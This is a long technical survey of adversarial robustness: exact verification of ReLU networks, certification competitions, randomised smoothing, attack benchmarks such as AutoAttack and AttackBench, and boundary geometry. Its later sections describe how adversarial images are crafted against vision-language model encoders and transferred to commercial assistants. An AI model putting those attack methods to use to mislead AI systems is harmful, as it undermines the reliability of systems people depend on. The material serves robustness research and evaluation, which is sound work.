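Katz et al. tested Reluplex on 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They bounded the distance from an input to the decision boundary by checking whether the advice could change within a given ℓ∞ radius. For one input, Reluplex found a change within 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. For another, proving that the advice could not change took six seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1.

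Tjeng and colleagues' method found minimum distances on handwritten digits 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Most of the speedup came from calculating tight lower and upper limits on each ReLU's input. If both limits have the same sign, the ReLU cannot switch between on and off, so it needs no binary variable. In one digit network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 could switch within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and checking an image took 3.5 seconds. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 546 ReLUs that could switch and took 136 seconds per image.

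This speed made it possible to calculate the exact robust accuracy of several digit classifiers. The table compares it with accuracy under projected gradient descent and with the accuracy that earlier methods could prove. Each row is a separate network trained to be robust. For CIFAR-10, the calculation reached the time limit on some images, so the table gives a range instead of an exact figure.

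| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Under gradient search | Exact | Earlier proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Digits, 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 82.5% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Digits, 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.8% | 49.8–50.2% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% | 21.5% |

At a budget of 0.4, the gradient search missed a harmful perturbation for almost one digit in ten. It was most likely to miss when the smallest such perturbation was just within the budget. The earlier proof method failed to prove robustness for another 13.5% of digits that were in fact robust.

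In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far the distances found by an ordinary attack were from the true minimum. They used a digit classifier with three layers of 24 hidden units and an adversarially trained copy. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used Reluplex to find the minimum distance to within 0.001.

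| Network and norm | Runs finished | Attack's mean distance | True mean minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack was close to optimal on average, but in many cases the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the one it found. In these cases, the attack had followed the gradient away from the nearest adversarial example and into a worse local minimum. Starting with a small step towards the true minimum fixed this, but random first steps did not help much.

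These averages cover only the runs that finished, which on the ordinary network tended to have shorter distances. The averages may not hold for the other images, let alone for larger networks.

The exact distances also confirm that adversarial training moved the boundary rather than just making it harder to find. Over the 35 cases that finished on both networks, the mean ℓ∞ distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, although the boundary moved closer to the image in seven of them.

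Calculating the exact minimum distance is still harder than checking whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed budget, because the solver has to search a much larger region. In *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021), the ℓ1 version of the minimum-distance problem was manageable only for small networks that classify digits.

### What verifiers handle in 2025 and 2026

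Larger networks need bounds that take less computation. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer. It is fast but ignores how units depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 1, then max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) can each be as high as 1, so interval arithmetic gives 2 as the upper bound on their sum. The true maximum is 1, because the two can't both be positive. Such errors build up over many layers. On small networks that classify digits, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best lower bound from fast methods was less than half the true ℓ∞ distance.

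The strongest current verifiers track linear relationships between units and, when the bounds are too loose, split ReLUs into cases. An annual competition compares them on fixed questions with time limits. The image and text classifiers below appeared in both the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and the 2026 competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

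| Classifier | Weights | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how difficult a question is. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, while the vision transformer questions allow every value to change by 1/255.

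In 2026, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Nearly a third of the questions were about the tiny sentence classifiers, and many others were about control systems. Vibecheck, which two people built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 questions settled.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a proof is much harder. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Ladner and colleagues want every program to eventually produce proofs that others can check.

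### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The 2026 competition also included networks trained to make proofs easier. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The table's last column adds the unresolved images to the certified ones, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved | Upper limit |
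|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

For the standard network at 8/255, the true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%, so certification misses at most 1.3 percentage points. The robust accuracy of the wide network at 2/255 is less certain. Its certified accuracy is lower than the standard network's, but it may be more robust because its upper bound is higher.

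Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network kept 46% accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest search they ran, about ten points above the maximum possible for these networks. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap does not mean that the search missed harmful perturbations for 10% of images. Mądry and colleagues' network may well be more robust, but a stronger search could still lower its 46%. If the verifier is correct, no attack within the budget can lower the certified 35.5%. Training for provable robustness seems to reduce actual robustness somewhat, as well as ordinary accuracy.

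### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which took its standard form in 2019, needs only a network's predicted labels, so it works on networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value is independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Suppose the network returns label A for a share p_A of noisy copies and the runner-up, B, for a share p_B. Let Φ(z) be the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The certified radius follows in three steps:

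1. Shifting the image by δ makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely, depending only on their position along δ. Label A loses the most if the network returns it exactly for the copies furthest back along δ. A flat surface at right angles to δ then separates them from the rest, at a position of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image.
2. The shift moves the centre of the noise a distance ‖δ‖ towards that surface. The probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the same argument, the probability of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).
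3. A remains more likely than B as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ.

Rearranging gives the certified radius in ℓ2:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. For R to reach the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 with the same noise, p_A would have to be about 0.977 and p_B about 0.023. More noise increases the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

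For a linear classifier with two classes, R is exactly the distance to the boundary. For other networks, it is a lower bound and may be far below the true distance. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network itself, and the smoothed classifier has to run the network many times per image.

In practice, researchers estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of error. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive label A, researchers can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence. That limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example.

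### Guarantees for text

Interval bounds can cover every combination of synonyms at once. Suppose a simple classifier adds up word scores and labels a review favourable if the total is positive. "Charming" and its synonyms score at least 0.9, "clever" and its synonyms at least 0.2, and "lovely" and its synonyms at least 0.5. If the other words add up to −1.0, the lowest possible total is 0.6, so no combination of these synonyms changes the label. With ten substitutes for each of the three words, this one calculation covers 1,331 texts. In 2019, teams led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang published methods for neural networks that enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a box and calculate bounds layer by layer.

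For the sentence classifiers in the verification competition, a separate language model turns each sentence and many edited versions of it into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the smallest box that contains them all. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that match no sentence. But a new edit of the sentence may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

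Guarantees on edit distance can use random deletion instead of noise. Suppose a classifier deletes each word with probability 0.9, labels what is left, and returns the most common label over many tries. After k edits, there is a 0.9ᵏ chance that every edited word is deleted, in which case the edits have no effect. The edits can therefore lower p_A and raise p_B by at most 1 − 0.9ᵏ each. If p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, up to four edits cannot change the label.

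A guarantee that the label stays the same under arbitrary edits can be undesirable, because some single-word swaps should change it. Restricting swaps to synonym sets avoids this problem only if every substitute keeps the meaning.

### Language models and their own boundaries

When there are few possible inputs, a researcher can find the nearest label change by trying them all. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven language models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They used three tasks, each with two possible answers:

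- Does a person earn more than $50,000, given their age and education? (1,920 inputs)
- Does a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors? (1,600 inputs)
- Does a patient have heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol? (1,936 inputs)

The researchers first recorded each model's answer to every input, which gave them a complete map of its decision boundary. They then prompted the model to revise each input so that it would have given the other answer. Such a revision is a counterfactual explanation, such as "if the blood pressure were 110, I would have predicted no heart disease". One prompt set no limit on the revision, while another asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer and explained how to measure it. The researchers checked each revision by looking up the model's earlier answer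 for the revised input.

Distance is the average change across the features, with each change measured as a fraction of that feature's range. If there are four features and the only change is one added bedroom, on a range from one to five, that feature changes by 0.25 and the distance is 0.0625. The table shows averages over the seven models. Excess distance is the distance from the original input to a successful revision, minus the distance to the nearest input with the other answer.

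| Task | Prompt | Answer changed | Excess distance | Exact nearest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No limit | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| | Smallest change | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House price | No limit | 95.6% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| | Smallest change | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | No limit | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| | Smallest change | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

When the prompt set no limit on the change, the models nearly always crossed the boundary but went far past it. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually stopped short of the boundary. Across all models and tasks, they found an exact nearest change 2.89% of the time with no limit and 14.9% of the time when asked for the smallest change. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

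Mayne and colleagues checked several other explanations, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. The pattern held across twenty rewordings of each prompt, three other distance measures and more random sampling. An unstable boundary could also make the task impossible, so they reworded the income question in 50 ways. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed revisions failed under all 50 wordings.

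Trouble with arithmetic could explain some failures, but not those of the strongest models. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek-R1 models were right at least 98% of the time. The other models scored between 58% and 72%.

The larger DeepSeek model's written reasoning suggests another cause. In 30 examples from the house-price task, the model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer, and it often referred to some other model's boundary. Instructing it to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

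These results measure how well a model can describe its boundary without testing any inputs, and a label-only search could do much better. They do not measure adversarial robustness, because the new answer may be correct. A larger house, for example, may really be worth more.

The method depends on very small input spaces. Ten features with ten values each would give ten billion inputs, and free text has far more. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on realistic inputs but could not test this, because the nearest change would be unknown. All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. Within the study, more capable models were not consistently better at the task.

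## How robustness is scored, and what the scores show

The exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is too hard to compute for most networks, so published robustness scores usually come from searches for small adversarial perturbations. A weak search misses the smallest ones, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

### When a failed search looks like robustness

A model can defeat a gradient search without being any more robust. Suppose a classifier gives an image the logits 4, 1 and 0, and someone multiplies all its logits by 100, which doesn't move the boundary. The top two logits are now 300 apart, so the softmax gives the second class a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and a search that follows it never moves. Under this attack, the model would appear to keep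 its full accuracy.

Defences can have the same effect unintentionally. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

Some of these defences processed the image with a step such as rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the network forwards but ignore it when computing gradients. Other defences changed the image at random, so the gradient was different each time. The attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

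A black-box search that beats a white-box one is a warning sign. White-box access gives the searcher more information, so a worse result suggests that the gradients are misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool, includes this comparison among its checks before a full evaluation. Testing a defence properly is still difficult even for experts, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write attacks against published image defences.

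### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make weak tests less common. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, which Scionis and colleagues list as follows:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.
- **APGD with a logit ratio** is the same search with a different loss.
- **FAB** is the boundary-following search described earlier.
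- **Square Attack** changes random square patches of the image and uses the model's scores but no gradients.

The logit ratio divides the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example above, the ratio is 3/4 before the multiplication and 300/400 after it, so rescaling the logits doesn't hide the gradient. Square Attack is a further safeguard because it can succeed even when every gradient is useless.

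AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, and each one only needs to try the images that the earlier ones failed on. An image counts as robust if all four fail. The number of queries therefore depends on how robust the model is. In Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests, AutoAttack used 192 queries per image on a model with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on a model with 67.8%.

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rankings cover 186 adversarially trained models: 98 for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 20 for CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 38 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 30 for ImageNet.

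Some researchers shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, which it describes as much less effective than the other attacks, and uses only a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

### Scoring the attacks

New attacks usually look better than older ones in the papers that introduce them, but those papers use different models, software and numbers of queries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of about 20 gradient attacks under the same conditions. Each attack ran with its default settings and could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks designed for a fixed perturbation budget, the benchmark searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded.

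The study reports 815 experiments, but its breakdown adds up to 650, with all 102 implementations tested on five CIFAR-10 networks (510 experiments) and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks (140).

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues compare its distances with the smallest distance that any attack found for each image:

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy, and A is the area under the robustness–perturbation curve that the attack produces. A* is the area under the curve for the best known distances, and ε₀ is the budget at which that curve reaches zero. Suppose a model labels four images correctly:

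| Image | Best distance from any attack | Distance from this attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The best curve reaches zero at 0.8, so ρ·ε₀ is 0.8. Each area is the average distance, with anything above 0.8 counted as 0.8. The area is 0.5 for the best distances and 0.525 for this attack, so the attack's optimality is (0.8 − 0.525)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.275/0.3, or about 92%. A score of 100% would mean that no other attack had done better, but the true minimum could still be smaller.

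No attack reached 100% on average. The best scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 92.9% in ℓ2 (DDN and APGD) to 98.4% in ℓ0 (σ-zero). Rony and Cinà helped develop DDN and σ-zero. Different attacks did best on different images, which is a good reason to combine them.

Different implementations of the same attack sometimes had very different scores:

| Attack | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
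| APGD, ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code) | about 26% (ART library) |
| APGD, ℓ2, ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) |
| APGD, ℓ∞, ImageNet | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) |

By default, the ART version starts from five random points instead of one, and it used up its queries before trying smaller perturbation budgets. With more queries, it might do much better. On ImageNet, the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the logit ratio. A default setting can therefore make the same model look fragile or robust.

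Cinà and colleagues also tested each attack with no limit on perturbation size. An attack should always succeed under this condition, because it can replace the image with a picture of something else. One library's version of a boundary-following attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ1 norm, which suggests a fault in the attack or its settings.

### How a single budget can mislead

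Testing at only one budget measures robustness incompletely, even if the search is perfect. The table shows the robust accuracy of two invented models at five ℓ2 budgets.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 48% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 33% |

A leaderboard that uses the standard budget of 0.5 would put A first. A leads there because its ordinary accuracy is higher, even though it loses 31 points between budgets of 0 and 0.5 while B loses 23. B is far more robust to slightly larger perturbations. If straight lines join the points, the area under the curve up to a budget of 1.0 is 0.56 for A and 0.61 for B. Using the area avoids choosing a single budget, but it hides A's advantage for small perturbations.

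### Ensembles that measure distance

Scionis and colleagues' *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, scores robustness with full curves across perturbation budgets instead of at a single budget. The study tests 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images for each model and norm. Its pool of attacks contains seven minimum-distance searches, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that adjusts its own budget. Most can restart from random points, and all can target specific wrong labels.

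Running the whole pool of attacks would take too many queries, so the researchers built smaller ensembles, using 17 of the models to choose the attacks. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly added whichever block of queries raised the average optimality most per query. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then tested the ensembles on the other 13 models. The table compares the largest ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13 models.

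| Norm | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy found, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The last two columns are the fairer test because AutoAttack is designed for a single budget. Scionis and colleagues drew its curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the points with straight lines. They also measured optimality against the best distances from their own pool, which favours ensembles from that pool.

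In ℓ2, AutoAttack sometimes missed a substantial share of the harmful perturbations. For one ImageNet model with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. In ℓ∞, the norm used for most RobustBench rankings, the ensembles never lowered AutoAttack's figure by more than 0.2 points on any of the 13 models. The standard ℓ∞ scores therefore change little when measured with a different set of gradient searches.

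The rankings depend much more on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Changes at very small budgets matter less, because the ranking there mostly reflects ordinary accuracy. In ℓ∞, just one pair of models changed order only at budgets above the standard one.

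Changing the norm has an even larger effect. Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences by comparing the area under each model's curve with that of a hypothetical model that, on each image, matches whichever tested model is most robust. The table shows this score for four CIFAR-10 models, each trained against perturbations in a different norm.

| Norm used in training | Score in ℓ0 | Score in ℓ1 | Score in ℓ2 | Score in ℓ∞ |
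|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 72.2% | 17.3% | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| ℓ1 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% |
| ℓ2 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% |

Each model scored highest of all 20 in the norm it was trained for. The ℓ∞ model kept 66.7% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget but only 7.8% at AutoAttack's standard ℓ1 budget of 12. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 models were more robust across norms.

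Because every distance is an upper bound, a test with few queries can be enough to reject a model. If the model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below a rival's curve after 12,000, running more queries on it can only widen the gap. A high curve is weaker evidence of robustness. All the searches in the pool follow gradients, so Scionis and colleagues caution that the ensembles do not faithfully test defences with misleading gradients. AutoAttack includes at least one attack that doesn't need gradients.

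### The most robust models and their ordinary accuracy

The table compares the leading RobustBench models, as *VanillaBench* listed them in July 2026, with vision transformers from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Data and budget | RobustBench leader | Wu and colleagues |
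|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% / 75.28% | 95.76% / 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% / 87.28% | 97.00% / 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% / 44.78% | 82.45% / 44.07% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% / 62.12% | not tested |

On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, robust accuracy has risen from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 to about 75%. The leading model on RobustBench mislabels 6.4% of the images without an attack and nearly a quarter under attacks within the budget. The newest model listed there dates from 2024, so more robust models may exist.

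Wu and colleagues' models are slightly less robust than the leaders but noticeably more accurate on ordinary images. Much of their success comes from training on an extra 50 million images from an image generator. When they trained a smaller transformer only on the original CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 77.2% on ordinary images and 56.9% under projected gradient descent. With nine generated images for every original one, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

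Even so, the 186 models on RobustBench trail ordinary models on unperturbed images, by the following margins in *VanillaBench*:

| Data and norm | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to a matching network | Most robust model's gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.0 points | 7.6 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
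| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.5 points | 17.5 points | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.9 points | 8.5 points | 12.2 points |

Comparing an adversarially trained model with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the ordinary model often has a better design or more training data. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but *VanillaBench* found exact matches for only 90 models and used similar networks for another 94. With exact matches alone, the average gap ranges from 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 to 14.0 for CIFAR-100. The ordinary models' accuracies also come from published results with different training methods, so small differences mean little.

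### Attacks on the image encoders of vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, and a language model writes an answer based on them. An attack can target the encoder alone, which is usually a small part of the model.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked the encoders of four small open models. They followed gradients for 50 steps to move an image's embedding either away from its original value or towards the embedding of a randomly chosen second image. The full model then described the altered image in a sentence, and another language model judged whether the meaning had changed or matched the second image.

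The table gives the success rates with a generous ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or almost 13 levels out of 255.

| Model | Description changed | Description matched the second image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Zini and colleagues do not report how often random noise of the same size changes the description, so the first column may include some ordinary variation between descriptions. Attacking only the encoder was also much faster. For Qwen2.5-VL, this attack produced an adversarial image in about 100 seconds, while a search through the full model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes.

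In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested encoders without the language model by classifying images from their embeddings. A gradient attack reduced the EVA-CLIP encoder's accuracy from 93.05% to 50.76% on CIFAR-100, and from 88.95% to 24.94% on a collection of bird species. Species often differ only in small details, so a small shift in the embedding may be enough to make the classifier mistake one for another.

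### Tests of whole vision-language systems

Attacks developed on open models can also work on commercial models whose weights are private. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered images so that several open encoders gave them embeddings close to those of a chosen target image, then submitted the altered images to commercial models. The attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, up from 40%, 40% and 85% for an earlier version.

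The improvement came from steadier gradients. The earlier version matched one random crop of the image at a time, and gradients from successive crops had almost nothing in common, even when the crops overlapped. Zhao and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of several crops at each step, matched the image to additional pictures similar to the target, and used a more varied set of encoders.

These success rates are higher than those of Zini and colleagues' targeted attack, even though that attack had white-box access to much smaller models. The two studies chose their targets and judged success differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that the 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision may reflect a weak search more than a robust model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows similar attacks working through the ordinary web interfaces of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash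 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one example, all three models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The paper's examples were selected, so they show that such attacks can work, but not how often.

Small changes to an input can also alter a model's answer when they aren't chosen to cause an error. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the exposure of images in a test of multi-step reasoning and counted how often the model's final answer changed.

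| Model | Accuracy on original images | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

Some original answers were wrong, so a changed answer is not always a new error. Jung and colleagues built their benchmark by searching for changes that altered an answer, using about 13 model calls per search on average. If the table also counts an image when any of several exposures changed the answer, the rate for a single random change would be lower than the table's.

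Moving an image can also change a model's answer. In one example from *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), shifting a picture two pixels to the left changes the answer from "yes" to "no". In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), shifting an image, or padding and cropping it, changed the answer to a multiple-choice question for 16–17% of images. Across all the changes tested, which also included rotation and added text, 37.6% of images had at least one changed answer.

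Misleading text in the question can have an even larger effect. Yu and colleagues found that adding a sentence that suggested the wrong bird species reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true-or-false questions from 71.49% to 28.69%.

None of these tests measures the smallest change that would alter an answer, but Jung and colleagues' analysis of two open models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3, suggests how a slight change can have a large effect. These models write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice of token has its own decision boundary. The researchers compared the answers to the original and altered images and found the points where the chosen tokens differed. At 93.0% of these points, the probabilities of the two most likely tokens were less than 0.3 apart, compared with 11.7% of other points. A slight change in exposure can reverse one of these close choices,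 and the model then continues its reasoning from a different token.

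## The measured shape of the boundary near real images

A robustness score depends on the distance from an image to the nearest point on the decision boundary. The searches used to compute these scores can also show how far away the boundary is in other directions, how sharply it bends, which labels lie beyond it, and whether another model's boundary is nearby. These properties vary greatly with direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows several flat slices through a network's input space near one image. The boundary looks sharply curved in two slices and straight in a third. In a slice along two random directions, it is very far away.

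### Random and worst-case directions

For the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs described earlier, a random perturbation had to be about 55 times as long as the shortest one to reach the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that a similar rule holds for boundaries that curve only slightly. If the shortest perturbation has length r and the input has d values, a random direction typically reaches the boundary at a distance of around √d · r.

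They also studied searches that may combine only m randomly chosen directions but can pick the best combination. The distance is then about

√(d/m) · r

In a d-dimensional input space, m random directions capture only about m/d of the squared length of the shortest adversarial perturbation. With m equal to a hundredth of d (about 31 directions for a CIFAR-10 image), the shortest adversarial perturbation that combines those directions is only ten times as long as the shortest one overall.

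Fawzi and colleagues tested this formula on four networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using a search similar to DeepFool. With m at a hundredth of d, the average distance was 4–10% longer than predicted. This close match suggests that the boundary bends very little over these distances. The boundary also looked nearly straight in direct slices, except where the borders of two different classes met.

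The allowed directions can be recognizable patterns rather than noise. Fawzi and colleagues restricted one search to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, and found one too faint to see that made a network label a photograph "pineapple". *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) explains that such a search can work if enough of the classifier's gradient lies within the allowed directions.

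### What curvature means

At any point on the boundary, a plane that contains the perpendicular and one direction along the surface cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature at that point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there, so a straight line has a curvature of 0.

The curvature usually depends on the direction of the slice. A pipe with a radius of 2, for example, has a curvature of 0.5 around its circumference and 0 along its length. These are the largest and smallest curvatures at any point on the pipe, and are called its principal curvatures. A surface in more dimensions has one principal curvature for each of a set of perpendicular directions along it. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

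The boundary bends towards the image where its curvature is positive and away from it where the curvature is negative. Suppose the nearest boundary point is a distance of 1 directly above the image. If the boundary is flat or bends away, moving sideways never reaches it. If it curves towards the image along a circle of radius 2, moving sideways reaches it after a distance of 1.73. The radius can't be less than 1, because another boundary point would then be closer to the image.

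### One perturbation for most images

Positive curvature helps explain why a single perturbation can change the labels of most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such perturbations by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation did not change an image's label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that did, added it to the perturbation, and trimmed the total to stay within a size limit.

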